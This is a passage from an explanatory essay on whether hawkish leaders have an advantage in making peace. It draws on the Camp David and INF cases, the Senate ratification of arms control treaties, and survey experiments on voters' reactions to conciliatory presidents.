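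The revolt in Begin's party made him less flexible. CIA analysts wrote in September 1978 that conservative opposition left him little room for further concessions on the West Bank unless he relied on Labor again. In speeches after the summit, he stressed that his concessions had been tactical. The autonomy talks produced no agreement, and Dayan resigned in October 1979 over how Begin was conducting them.

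The terms of the deal could explain its popularity just as well as Begin's reputation does. CIA analysts believed that almost all Israelis opposed an independent Palestinian state, and Begin had given up Sinai, which most Israelis valued much less than the West Bank. Labor, supposedly the more dovish party, had founded the Sinai settlements when it was in government, and in the September debate it proposed that the government reconsider keeping some of them. Begin was a hawk on the West Bank, where Labor was more willing to give up some territory, but he was hardly to Labor's right on Sinai. A fair test of the hawk's advantage would require a concession on the West Bank, which Begin refused to make.

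### Sadat's position at home

William Quandt, an American negotiator at Camp David, thought Sadat seemed unworried about Egyptian opinion, which is part of Goldfien's evidence that Sadat could ignore it. Security men broke up student protests against Sadat's trip to Jerusalem. Several of his foreign ministers and other senior aides resigned during the negotiations, and he carried on without them. Arab governments isolated Egypt, but crowds in Cairo welcomed Sadat home from Camp David.

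CIA analysts considered the officer corps' attitude especially important to Sadat, and reported that it remained favourable because he was recovering all of Sinai. Sadat may therefore have looked free of constraints because he had won what the officers wanted. If he had accepted the Israeli settlements, as Begin asked, the officers might have become a serious check on him, whether he was a hawk or a dove.

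On 6 October 1981, soldiers shot and killed Sadat at a parade in Cairo marking the anniversary of the 1973 war. Their leader, an army lieutenant named Khalid Islambouli, belonged to a militant Islamist group. The killers condemned the peace with Israel, but the treaty was one of several motives. They also wanted an Islamic state, and a month earlier Sadat had ordered the arrest of more than 1,500 of his opponents.

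Goldfien does not discuss Sadat's assassination. It doesn't refute his claim that an autocratic dove can deliver peace, since Sadat had already delivered it. His successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept the treaty, and Israel completed its withdrawal from Sinai the following April. The Israeli defence minister, Ezer Weizman, had predicted in the 1979 debate that Egypt's other leaders would continue Sadat's policy without him. But the murder shows that an autocrat who faces no voters can still be killed for making peace, and other Arab leaders must have noticed. Elected leaders face this danger too. In 1995 an Israeli who opposed Rabin's agreements with the Palestinians assassinated him.

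### What Reagan and Gorbachev saw in each other

Ronald Reagan went into politics because he opposed communism. In 1976 he ran against President Ford from the right and attacked détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union. At his first press conference as president, in 1981, he called détente a "one-way street". Senior Communists chose Mikhail Gorbachev as Soviet leader in 1985, after his predecessor died. Gorbachev had thought from the start that the invasion of Afghanistan was a mistake, and on a visit to Britain in 1984 he had called for eliminating nuclear weapons.

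Gorbachev behaved as Goldfien expects an autocratic dove to behave. He replaced the veteran foreign minister Andrei Gromyko with Eduard Shevardnadze, who was open to cooperation. He proposed to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 and was flexible about inspections of Soviet nuclear sites, an issue that had held up earlier talks. According to Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, Gorbachev felt no need to explain the full direction of his foreign policy to the Soviet people.

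Some of Reagan's officials wanted to dismiss Gorbachev's nuclear proposals as a publicity stunt. Reagan overruled them, and wrote in his diary that the United States would be "hard put to explain how we could turn it down". After their first meeting, in Geneva in 1985, he thought Gorbachev was less rigid than earlier Soviet leaders and might make practical agreements. Goldfien found no sign that Reagan worried about whether Soviet public opinion would accept a deal. In December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles, which Reagan then had to get through the Senate. In polls that month, twice as many Americans viewed Gorbachev favourably as unfavourably.

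Gorbachev's interest in a hawkish partner is harder to establish. In July 1986 Richard Nixon visited him in Moscow and urged him to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a more dovish president. The journalist James Mann writes that Gorbachev needed little persuading. After Reagan's death in 2004, Gorbachev wrote that the most important thing about him was that he "had the trust of the American people". Neither statement is strong evidence, since Nixon had been promoting the argument for dealing with hawks since 1971 and Gorbachev was writing a tribute. Gorbachev also had reasons to deal with Reagan whether or not he preferred a hawk, because Reagan would be president until January 1989 and the Soviet economy was already in trouble.

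Unlike Sadat, Gorbachev had colleagues with the power to constrain him. In August 1991 a group that included his defence minister and the head of the KGB detained him at his holiday home and tried to take over the government. They acted mainly to stop a treaty that would have loosened Moscow's control over the Soviet republics, and the coup failed within three days. In Goldfien's account, well-informed officials like these can judge policy for themselves, but having the same information as Gorbachev did not resolve their disagreement with him about what the Soviet state was for.

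### How a foreign public judges an offer

Goldfien's claim that democracies like to deal with foreign doves draws on *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (2022), in which Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested how Americans respond to a peaceful gesture from a rival. In two survey experiments in the spring of 2021, participants read about a tense competition between the United States and Russia in the Arctic in 2027. The Russian leader, described as ruling a non-democracy, announced that he would close some Arctic bases. Mattes and Weeks randomly varied the number of bases and whether he was known for preferring military or diplomatic solutions, so that they could measure the effect of each.

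In one experiment, with 2,186 participants, the United States began with nine bases and Russia with seven. In the other, with 2,389 participants, the United States began with seven and Russia with nine. Mattes and Weeks then asked participants whether the American president should build more bases, keep the same number or close some.

| Bases at the start | Russia's gesture | Americans who would close US bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
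|---|---|---|---|
| US 9, Russia 7 | Closes one | 37% | 16 points |
| US 9, Russia 7 | Closes five | 45% | 12 points |
| US 7, Russia 9 | Closes one | 18% | 3 points (not statistically significant) |
| US 7, Russia 9 | Closes seven | 44% | 6 points |

Participants trusted doves more. In both experiments, when Russia closed a single base, they were 31 points more likely to think a dove wanted peace than to think a hawk did. Trust did not help much when the United States would still have had fewer bases than Russia, because most people then opposed closing any, whoever was asking.

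Mattes and Weeks expected larger concessions to narrow the gap between hawks and doves, since a leader planning an attack would be unlikely to close most of their bases. The gap did not shrink by a statistically significant amount in either experiment. They also found no support for the idea that people favoured doves because doves seemed easier to exploit. Participants who resembled political elites in education, income and interest in politics answered much like everyone else.

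These results fit Goldfien's expectation about autocratic doves. They don't test his expectation that foreigners prefer a hawk when the other country is a democracy, because the Russian leader was always an autocrat. Mattes and Weeks think the dove's advantage should apply widely, so the two theories disagree about how a foreign government would have viewed Begin or Reagan. The experiments also didn't tell participants whether the Russian leader could win support at home for an agreement. A real negotiator would have advisers to assess that, and might accept a less trustworthy partner who could win that support. Joe Clare, another political scientist, suggests a third possibility, that foreign governments favour a dove when a hawkish opposition might take over, because they expect worse terms from the hawk.

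### Two cases in the same box

Goldfien chose two rivalries that differed in most respects. Egypt and Israel shared a border and disputed territory, while the superpowers did neither. The military balance was becoming more even between Egypt and Israel but less even between the superpowers. He reasons that if a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove made peace in both cases, the pairing probably mattered. But both cases are successes with the same pairing, so they don't show how often that pairing fails or how often others succeed. For instance, if hawks led most democracies with serious rivals, most peace agreements those democracies made would involve a hawk even if hawks had no advantage.

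Comparing each rivalry before and after a change of leader gives limited evidence of how much the leader mattered. Reagan dealt with three Soviet leaders before Gorbachev and reached no comparable agreement with any of them. Sadat tried for years to deal with Labor governments in Israel and got only limited military disengagements, but he had a treaty within two years of Begin's election. Both breakthroughs came shortly after one side changed leaders, but other things had changed too. The Soviet economy had worsened by the time Gorbachev took over, and by 1977 war with Egypt had convinced many Israelis that they could not hold Sinai safely forever.

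Goldfien tried to avoid labelling leaders with hindsight by looking only at what they believed before or soon after they took office. The rule is sensible, but it classifies Sadat as a dove based on private remarks to American diplomats and leaves out the war he started three years later. Israelis had seen that war but had not heard the remarks. Judged by how he looked to the other side, Sadat could be called a hawk until he landed in Israel, and the Wilson Center essay's description of him as a hard-liner is defensible. Soviet leaders before Gorbachev had also called for nuclear disarmament, so Gorbachev's 1984 speeches were weaker evidence at the time that he was a dove than they seem now.

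The meeting that gave the thesis its name also falls outside the favoured pairing. Mao had sent Chinese troops to fight the Americans in Korea, and few people in 1972 would have called him a dove, even though he said he liked rightists. One exception does little to weaken a theory about odds, but estimating those odds requires counting failures as well as successes. Lists of international rivalries range from several dozen to more than a hundred cases, and Goldfien leaves it to later research to count how often each type of leader in them tried to make peace and succeeded.

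## Winning over legislators for arms control treaties

The missile treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 could not take effect until the Senate agreed to it. The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block a treaty that the other 66 support. A president who signs a treaty therefore has to persuade senators as well as voters.

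Most senators know little more than voters about missiles or inspections, so they follow colleagues who specialise in these subjects. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) quotes Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, who said in 1979 that on such a complicated subject "you look around for somebody you can trust". Voters depend on the same specialists, if they notice the subject at all. In a Pew survey of December 2010, just before the Senate voted on a nuclear treaty with Russia, 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. A well-known hawk who supports a treaty can therefore persuade other senators and reassure the few voters who are paying attention.

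Kreps and colleagues argue that a dove can win over legislators, but only with extra concessions, usually more military spending in areas that the treaty doesn't cover. They call these concessions a ratification premium. In their view, Hubert Humphrey could have gone to China if he had won in 1968, but "his ticket would have been more expensive".

### Why a bought endorsement can still persuade

In their model, a president proposes an arms treaty to a rival that may or may not keep its word. The president knows which, and so does a specialist senator, the endorser. The senator whose vote decides the outcome does not. All three care about how much of the country's wealth is left for civilian use and about how strong its forces are compared with the rival's. If the country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military and the rival spends *f*, each person's satisfaction is

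(1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

where *g* is that person's hawkishness, the weight they give to relative strength.

Suppose both states spend 20% of their resources on their forces. The treaty would cut this to 10% for the home state and 15% for the rival, and the rival will accept nothing less. This would free a tenth of the home state's resources. The home state's share of the two states' combined strength would fall from 50% to 40% if the rival complies, and to 33% if the rival cheats and stays at 20%. The table gives each person's gain or loss in hundredths.

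| | Hawkishness (g) | If the rival complies | If the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.4 | +6 | +3.3 |
| Hawkish president | 0.9 | +1 | −5 |
| Deciding senator | 0.8 | +2 | −3.3 |
| Endorser | 1.2 | −2 | −10 |

The hawkish president signs a treaty only if the rival will comply, so the deciding senator can safely vote for it. The dovish president wants to cut the military anyway and would sign even if the rival were going to cheat. Knowing this, the deciding senator, without other guidance, will support the dove's treaty only if the rival seems at least 62.5% likely to comply.

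The endorser could settle the doubt, but dislikes this treaty even when the rival is honest. To win the endorsement, the president can offer a side payment, meaning a concession on something else the endorser wants, such as a new bomber. The concession has to be worth 2 points if the rival will comply and 10 if it will cheat. A dovish president who knows that the rival will comply gains 6 from the treaty, so giving up 2 is worthwhile. If the president knows that the rival will cheat, the gain is only 3.3, too little to justify giving up 10. The deciding senator can therefore infer from a small concession that the treaty is safe, even when everybody can see that the endorser got something in return.

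The president would have to offer more to win over the deciding senator directly. That senator doesn't know what the rival intends, so the offer would have to be larger than a president with a bad treaty would make (here, more than 3.3 points). If the rival would accept smaller cuts, the president could also propose a more modest treaty that the endorser likes, without offering anything else.

Party rivalry makes endorsements harder to win. If a senator from the other party values the president's defeat at 4 points, a dovish president must give up 6 points instead of 2 to win that senator's endorsement, and 6 is everything the dove would gain. Kreps and colleagues point out that this senator behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator with no partisan motive. A dove's trouble in the Senate is therefore not enough by itself to show that senators doubted the dove's judgement.

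The rival in the model doesn't bargain or react. A real rival might refuse to give up missiles if the Senate demands a new American bomber in return for approving the treaty, though Kreps and colleagues found no sign that Moscow objected to the military spending that Carter and Obama offered senators.

### Fifteen agreements

Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements that American presidents have signed since 1945. Congress or the Senate approved all nine that Republicans signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. The two that failed were SALT II, Carter's treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which never came to a vote, and a ban on nuclear tests, which the Senate rejected in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. With so few cases, the difference could easily be luck. If two of the 15 had failed at random, both would have been Democrats' agreements one time in seven.

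The margins differ more clearly. No agreement that a Republican president signed drew more than six votes against it in the Senate, whereas four of the five Democratic agreements that reached a vote drew at least 15. At least 83% of the Democratic senators who voted supported each agreement, whichever party's president had signed it. Republican support was at least 88% for every agreement signed by a Republican, but 32% for Obama's treaty with Russia and 7% for the test ban. A hawkish president thus gets the doves' votes as well as most of his own party's. Sceptical senators may trust a hawk's word, but the pattern would look the same if Republicans simply opposed Democrats.

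### What Nixon and Carter paid

In May 1972 Nixon signed a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement limiting long-range missile launchers, known together as SALT I. The Senate approved each by 88 votes to 2. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had demanded new weapons in return for their support, and Nixon promised money for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Kissinger later wrote that the administration was "determined to do" this anyway. Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, objected that the Soviets would keep more missiles, but accepted a promise to seek equal numbers next time. Alexander Haig expected trouble from the Republican right but thought they had "nowhere else to go".

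Carter took office promising to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and soon cancelled the B-1 bomber. According to American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996), he expected to finish SALT II quickly and move on to much deeper cuts, but he did not finish it until June 1979. Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, was preparing to run for president and also opposed it.

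The White House then turned to Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whose lead other senators followed on military questions. Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3%. Carter resisted in public for months, partly because liberal senators had warned him against raising military spending to win support for arms control. He then announced an increase of about 4% on 12 December 1979.

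Nixon's weapons were expensive too, but Kreps and colleagues count little of that spending as a premium because Nixon wanted the weapons anyway. Their measure therefore depends on what a president would have preferred. Kissinger's memoirs are weak evidence of Nixon's preferences, since negotiators don't like to admit that they paid for support. But Nixon had requested extra money for Trident before he concluded the agreements, which supports Kissinger's account.

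### SALT II and Reagan's missile treaty

Carter's bargain with Nunn was never tested. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay the treaty, as the Federation of American Scientists records. Kreps and colleagues think he had come close, and cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgement that the Senate would have approved SALT II in mid or late August. Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the Joint Chiefs in the negotiations and resigned just before the signing, disagreed. He estimated in an oral history, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, that the treaty had about 55 votes, and said it had been "dead in the water" for months before the invasion.

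Rowny opposed the treaty, so he had reason to think it hopeless, but both men could be right about different months. In late August a public dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba halted the treaty's progress. Five days after Carter announced his larger budget, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to Carter that America's military position was still slipping, so the increase had not yet won Nunn's endorsement.

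Eight years later Reagan's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty passed easily. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)* gives the terms of Carter's treaty.

| | SALT II | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| President | Carter, a dove | Reagan, a hawk |
| Signed | June 1979 | December 1987 |
| Main terms | At most 2,250 long-range missile launchers and bombers each; the Soviets would remove about 270, the Americans none | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km; the Soviets destroyed 1,846, the Americans 846 |
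| Verification | Satellites and other remote methods | Inspectors on site as well |
| Concession on defence spending | Planned growth raised from 3% to about 4% a year | None comparable |
| Soviet troops in Afghanistan | Invaded in December 1979 | Began leaving in May 1988 |
| Senate vote | None | 93 to 5, May 1988 |

Nearly everything else favoured Reagan too, so the contrast may not be the textbook case of the hawk's advantage that it appears to be. Gorbachev gave up more than two missiles for every American one and let inspectors into Soviet bases, so senators had less need to take the president's word. Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan 12 days before the vote. Reagan had already carried out a large military build-up, so hawks had less to ask for.

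The concessions senators won from Reagan were mostly procedural. Democrats, including Nunn, insisted on a condition that barred any president from later reinterpreting the treaty without the Senate's consent.

Republican loyalty gave Reagan more votes than he needed for the INF Treaty. If only 32% of Republicans had supported it, as with Obama's treaty in 2010, it would have received about 67 of the 98 votes cast, one more than the minimum. A Democratic president with the same terms might have narrowly won approval, but any Republican who could deliver a few votes could have demanded concessions in return.

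### A closer match: Bush and Obama

Two later treaties with Russia are much more alike. George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Obama's New START of 2010 set the limit at 1,550, but it counted each bomber as a single warhead however many it could carry, so by some counts Bush's cuts were deeper. The Senate approved Bush's treaty 95 to 0, although it contained no new inspections and Senator John Kerry called it flimsy.

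New START had its own inspections and needed at least nine Republican votes. Obama promised $80 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal, then raised the figure to about $85 billion to win over Jon Kyl, in effect the Senate Republicans' negotiator. Kyl still opposed the treaty. Obama kept the funding offer open and won endorsements from Senator Bob Corker of Tennessee and five former Republican secretaries of state. The Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26.

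Kyl's conduct doesn't fit the model, in which an endorser who receives the agreed price gives the endorsement. Other evidence fits better. Senator Jeff Sessions expressed the doubt about doves when he argued that people who wanted a world without nuclear weapons would not negotiate hard enough. Michael McFaul, who worked for Obama, thought Bush could have told senators "trust us" and Obama could not. But Russia had invaded Georgia between the two treaties, the parties had moved further apart, and Republicans had an election-year reason to deny Obama a success. Obama also agreed that the arsenal needed modernising, so only part of the $85 billion was a concession to win support.

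### Hawks inside the government

A president can also seek a hawk's endorsement by giving a hawk a job. Elizabeth Saunders, who co-wrote *The Ratification Premium*, said at the launch of her book on elites and war that Democratic presidents fear the stereotype of "the wimpy dove" and bring in hawks or Republicans to protect themselves (Brookings Institution transcript, *The Insiders' Game*, 2024).

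Malis (2024), in *Foreign Policy Appointments*, found that between 1947 and 2024, Democratic presidents had a Republican defence secretary for 17 of their 37 years in office, while Republican presidents had a Democrat for none of their 40. Across 58 countries, dovish leaders had a defence minister from a hawkish party 24% of the time, while hawkish leaders had one from a dovish party 9% of the time. Leaders didn't freely choose all of these ministers, because coalition parties bargain over ministries, but Malis found a similar pattern in presidential systems.

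In Malis's model, an independent minister is useful because voters infer that a policy is sound when a minister who could protest publicly stays silent. But voters also give the leader less credit for a sensible policy if they think the minister was behind it. Dovish leaders did rely on hawks a little less often as elections approached, in 20% of years compared with 27% at other times.

Hawks who serve in an administration want something in return for their support. Saunders said on the Democracy Paradox podcast (*The Last Episode*, 2024) that a Democrat who wants to protect a domestic programme may agree to "fight a little bit", but the hawks then demand more. She calls this the dove's curse, and her main example is Lyndon Johnson, who ended up with 500,000 troops in Vietnam. Hawkish leaders can win over doves with smaller concessions. George W. Bush won the support of his secretary of state,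 Colin Powell, for the Iraq war by going to the United Nations first, which did not stop the war. Saunders thinks a dove would have to offer far more to get someone like John Bolton to argue publicly against a war.

Such an appointment backfired for Carter. He had accepted Rowny on the negotiating team to please Jackson, but Rowny came to oppose the treaty he had helped negotiate and knew in detail.

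Dovish leaders can refuse to make concessions to hawks. Joe Biden filled his administration with people who would go along with a full withdrawal from Afghanistan, and few of them blamed each other in public when it went badly in 2021. His popularity fell, but he still passed a major climate and health law the next year because it depended on his own party's votes. Saunders suggests that polarisation has made looking weak less damaging to a president's domestic plans, even as it makes a treaty harder to ratify. Hawkish leaders also face political constraints. Burrows (2026), in *Would a China War Scenario Break the Insiders’ Hold?*, notes that the Republican right pressed Nixon not to admit defeat in Vietnam, whatever freedom he had over China.

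### Agreements that avoid the two-thirds vote

Presidents can avoid the premium by using agreements that don't need a two-thirds Senate vote. An executive agreement is binding under international law, but the president can make it alone or with simple majorities in both houses of Congress, as Nixon did with the Interim Agreement. A political commitment, such as the Shanghai Communiqué, has no legal force and needs no vote, although Congress may still control the money to carry it out, as it did with Clinton's agreement with North Korea. Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents to choose these forms more often as polarisation makes treaties harder to ratify.

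Obama avoided a treaty vote on the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Congress gave itself a chance to reject the deal, but because Obama could veto a rejection, he needed the support of 34 senators instead of the 67 required for a treaty. This also made the deal easier for a later president to undo. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen", and Donald Trump abandoned it in May 2018.

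Informal promises to follow an unratified treaty sometimes last for years. The United States and the Soviet Union both pledged to observe SALT II, although the Senate never approved it. Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, yet he broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

Ratified treaties are harder to leave than other agreements, but a president can still withdraw from them without another vote. George W. Bush withdrew from Nixon's treaty on missile defences in 2002, and Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. Each had lasted about 30 years. Comparing them with the unratified Iran deal probably exaggerates how much ratification helps an agreement last, because presidents tend to submit agreements that already have wide support, and that support may be why they last.

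Side payments can outlast the treaty they helped to pass. New START remained in force throughout Trump's first term and expired in February 2026, the latest date its terms allowed. The modernisation of the American nuclear arsenal, which Obama promised to fund to get the treaty through the Senate, is still under way.

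## Survey experiments on hawks, doves and voters

No pollster in 1971 seems to have asked Americans what they would think of a Democratic president going to Beijing. Comparing real treaties doesn't isolate the effect of a president's reputation either, because Bush and Obama differed in much more than reputation when each sent the Senate an agreement with Russia. Survey experiments avoid this problem by using fictional presidents. Researchers write several versions of a short story about a president and a rival country, varying a few details such as the president's reputation, and a computer randomly assigns each reader one version. Random assignment makes the groups of readers alike on average in party, age and everything else. If one group approves of the president more than another, by more than chance would explain, the cause must be a difference between the versions.

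Random assignment also avoids the bias that arises because real leaders choose when to make peace. Goldfien cites research suggesting that dovish leaders pursue diplomacy with rivals when they are comfortably ahead in the polls, because they expect it to reduce their support. If so, the doves who pursued diplomacy in the historical record would mostly be those who could withstand the loss, and peacemaking would look safer for doves than it is.

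### A withdrawal from the Arctic

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) reports the best-known of these experiments. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens in April and May 2017. Respondents read a story set in 2027, when US relations with China are very tense and the Arctic is a flashpoint. The future date makes readers less likely to picture a real president, and the Arctic setting keeps them from worrying about abandoning an ally, as they might if the story were about Taiwan.

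The president, a man named Richards, is either a hawk or a dove, and a Democrat or a Republican. Blair and Schwartz later repeated the experiment with very similar wording in *The Gendered Peace Premium* (2021). Their hawk has a reputation for favouring military solutions and believes that peace depends on being "ready for war". Their dove favours diplomacy, would use force only as a last resort, and says that "the only way to achieve peace is to act peacefully".

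Half of Mattes and Weeks's respondents then read that the president had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises there. The other half read that he had kept to the existing policy. Everyone said whether they approved of how he was doing his job and answered questions about their reasons. Finally, they read that China had responded to the withdrawal either with friendship or by taking advantage of the United States, and rated the president again.

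Mattes and Weeks (2018) summarised the results for a general audience shortly before Trump's first meeting with Kim Jong-un. The table compares presidents who withdrew troops with presidents with the same reputation who kept them in place.

| Reputation | Disapproval after the withdrawal | If China responded with friendship | If China took advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 35 points higher | Lost support | Lost significantly more support than a hawk |
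| Hawk | 12 points higher | Gained support | Lost support |

Mattes and Weeks measure the hawk's advantage as the difference between the two increases, which is 23 points. In the experiment, only a hawkish president whose gesture succeeded gained by making one.

The penalty for a successful dove is the most surprising of these results. People who have seen a policy work should need to rely less on the president's reputation to judge it. Perhaps respondents thought the dove had been lucky, or worried about what he would give away next.

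### How much a dove loses

Doves in this experiment lost support whatever China did, rather than just gaining less than hawks. The 35 points are a change in disapproval, so whether most people end up disapproving depends on how many disapproved of the president to begin with.

Suppose that 25% of people disapprove of a dove who keeps the troops in place and 40% disapprove of a hawk who does. If a withdrawal raised those figures to 60% and 52%, the hawk would end up only 8 points better off than the dove. If both had started at 30%, the same increases would take them to 65% and 42%. In both examples, withdrawing raises disapproval of the hawk by 23 points less than disapproval of the dove. But in the first, 15 of those points are credit the dove would have earned by standing firm, which for a dove is also acting against type.

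The change in support matters most to a president deciding whether to attempt peace, because it measures how much support the attempt would lose. For an agreement that has to survive a vote or an election, the final level of support matters more. A popular dove could lose the full 35 points and still have more supporters than an unpopular hawk.

### Why respondents trusted the hawk

Mattes and Weeks tested two explanations separately and found support for both. Respondents were more confident that the withdrawal served the national interest when a hawk had ordered it, as Cukierman and Tommasi's theory predicts. They were also more likely to see a hawk who withdrew troops as a moderate, the inference voters draw in Schultz's model. Blair and Schwartz found the same two differences, and their respondents also thought the hawk more trustworthy.

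These answers are weaker evidence than the approval ratings because Mattes and Weeks could randomly assign a leader's reputation but not respondents' confidence in the policy. Someone who dislikes the dove for any reason may call his policy unwise and his views extreme because of that dislike. A more direct test would tell some respondents that independent experts considered the withdrawal safe. If doubts about the policy hurt the dove, that information should help a dove more than a hawk.

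### A repetition, with women as president

Blair and Schwartz surveyed 2,141 American adults in October 2020 and July 2021. Respondents read about a fictional president who withdrew a third of American forces from the Arctic, and for half of them the president was a woman. Doves again lost more support than hawks, but the difference was 12.8 points, just over half the gap Mattes and Weeks had found.

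Chance could account for the gap between the two estimates. If the groups were equal in size and opinion in each was split about evenly, the margin of error would be roughly 11 points either way for the first estimate and 8 or 9 for the second. A true advantage in the teens would be consistent with both surveys.

After respondents learned that China had withdrawn its own forces and agreed to share the Arctic's resources, the dove's disadvantage shrank to 3.9 points. If reputation made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in twelve, which misses the usual standard of one in twenty. The disadvantage was a clearer 7.2 points among people who correctly answered a factual question about the story. But they answered it after reading the story, so dropping those who got it wrong can make the groups less alike. Success may therefore remove more of a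 dove's penalty than the 2017 survey suggested.

Blair and Schwartz were mainly interested in women leaders. They argued that many people assume women lean towards peace, and would therefore discount a woman's peace proposal as they discount a dove's. In a separate survey of 892 people in August 2021, they left out the president's reputation, so respondents could judge the president only by gender and party. The table shows how many more points of support one kind of president lost than another for making the same gesture.

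| Extra loss of support | Survey with reputations (2,141 people) | Survey without reputations (892 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Doves compared with hawks | 12.8 | Not tested |
| Women compared with men | Not statistically significant | 11.6 |
| Democrats compared with Republicans | Not statistically significant | Not statistically significant |
| Doves compared with hawks, after China cooperated | 3.9 | Not tested |
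| Women compared with men, after China cooperated | −1.1 (not statistically significant) | 1.7 (not statistically significant) |

The penalty for women indirectly supports the theory about hawks. In the smaller survey, respondents were 11 points less likely to think the president had chosen the best strategy for dealing with China when the conciliatory president was a woman rather than a man. Gender mattered much less when Blair and Schwartz told people whether the president was a hawk, as one would expect if people had been using gender to guess the president's leanings. However, the penalty in the smaller survey remained after they adjusted for how hawkish respondents thought the president was. Conciliatory women also lost 17 points more than men on competence, so some of the penalty may be ordinary prejudice about who can handle national security.

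The results for different kinds of voters are less dependable. In the smaller survey, Republicans penalised women by 23.6 points, and other respondents did so by 6.2. In the larger one, the biggest penalty, 20 points, came from Democrats judging Republican women. Blair and Schwartz called that result somewhat surprising, and it came from an analysis they had not planned. Because the pattern reversed between two similar surveys, neither result deserves much confidence yet.

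*Why More Female Leaders Won't Lead to More Peace* (Schwartz and Blair, 2024) reports an experiment from 2019 in which a president responds to an invasion of another country. Respondents punished female presidents about 14 points less than male presidents for threatening force, but about 20 points more for making a threat and then backing down. A woman who wants to be president thus has reason to build a hawkish reputation early. Barnett Rubin, an adviser on Afghanistan in the Obama administration, said this was why Hillary Clinton, as secretary of state, was reluctant to pursue peace with the Taliban.

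### Party as a substitute for reputation

Voters usually know a president's party, even when they know nothing about the president's foreign policy record. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) used two large, representative surveys to test whether party changes how Americans judge a president in a crisis. In the survey scenarios, the president stayed out of a dispute, won a concession by making a threat, made a threat and backed down, or fought a war and either won or lost it. They measured approval of Democratic and Republican presidents after each outcome, with the other party in Congress either supporting or criticising the president.

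Republican presidents were more popular than Democratic ones after peaceful outcomes, specifically among independents, while Democratic presidents were more popular after lost wars. When the opposition in Congress was critical, a Democrat could do better by fighting a war that achieved nothing than by staying out. Respondents disliked presidents of either party who backed down from a threat. Trager and Vavreck conclude that politicians gain by doing what people expect of their party when in Congress and the opposite when president. They suggest this may be why foreign policy often changes little when a new party takes over.

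Endorsements from the opposing party also mattered. Support from Republicans in Congress raised the approval of Democratic presidents who chose peace, but support from Democrats helped Republican presidents only if they went to war. Carter sought Sam Nunn's endorsement of SALT II for much the same reason. A dove who can get such an endorsement may regain some of the support lost to a dovish reputation.

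Later experiments give little support to the idea that Republicans have the hawk's advantage simply because of their party. Mattes and Weeks found no overall difference between the parties, although a dovish reputation hurt Democrats more than Republicans. Blair and Schwartz found no significant difference even when party was one of the few things respondents knew. They mention other research in which the public had only weak expectations about how the two parties differ on foreign policy. Trager and Vavreck were already presenting their research in 2007, when a Republican president was fighting an unpopular war in Iraq, and the war may have affected how their respondents saw the parties. The outcomes they studied also differ from rapprochement, because a president who stays out of a dispute between other countries isn't offering a rival anything.

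### When the rival gives nothing back

Leaders can also lose support if they keep making concessions that the other side doesn't return. Goldfien cites research in which the public punished leaders for "over-cooperating" with a rival in this way. In a survey experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found that citizens are more willing to support conciliation when the rival responds positively. Mattes and Weeks's respondents also turned against both hawkish and dovish presidents after China exploited the withdrawal.

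Real rapprochement involves a series of such exchanges. For a draft paper, *Patterns of Cooperation and Public Opinion on Rapprochement*, Han and Chadefaux (2026) surveyed 2,324 American adults between July and September 2025. Respondents read about a possible reduction of forces in the South China Sea in 2028. In four groups, the amount of Chinese cooperation was the same, but its pattern was steady, erratic, increasing or decreasing. A fifth group read about cooperation with no particular pattern, and a sixth read about no cooperation.

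Any Chinese cooperation made people more willing to reduce American naval deployments, but erratic or decreasing cooperation had less effect than cooperation with no stated pattern. The experiment did not include the president's reputation, so it can't show whether a hawk would keep more support than a dove as the rival's cooperation faded. It suggests that reactions to a first gesture, which the 23 points and the 12.8 points measure, may not last long. People who have watched a rival keep its word for two years have better evidence about the policy than the president's reputation.

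### From an invented president to a real one

Real presidents seldom have reputations as clear as President Richards's. In a 2014 poll that Blair and Schwartz cite, about a third of Americans thought Hillary Clinton was a hawk, a third thought she was a dove and a third weren't sure, though she had already been a senator and secretary of state and had run for president. On a measure of how hawkish members of Congress were, she scored between Barack Obama and John Kerry, and all three scores were very close.

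The words "hawk" and "dove" may confuse people. When YouGov asked Americans which they were without defining the terms, 31% chose dove, 20% chose hawk and about half were unsure. YouGov found in March 2026 that some people answered a question about using military force differently when it included the two words. The experiments avoid this problem by describing the president's views in full. This makes the comparison clearer but gives participants more information about the president than many voters have, so a typical hawk's advantage is probably smaller in real life than in the experiments.

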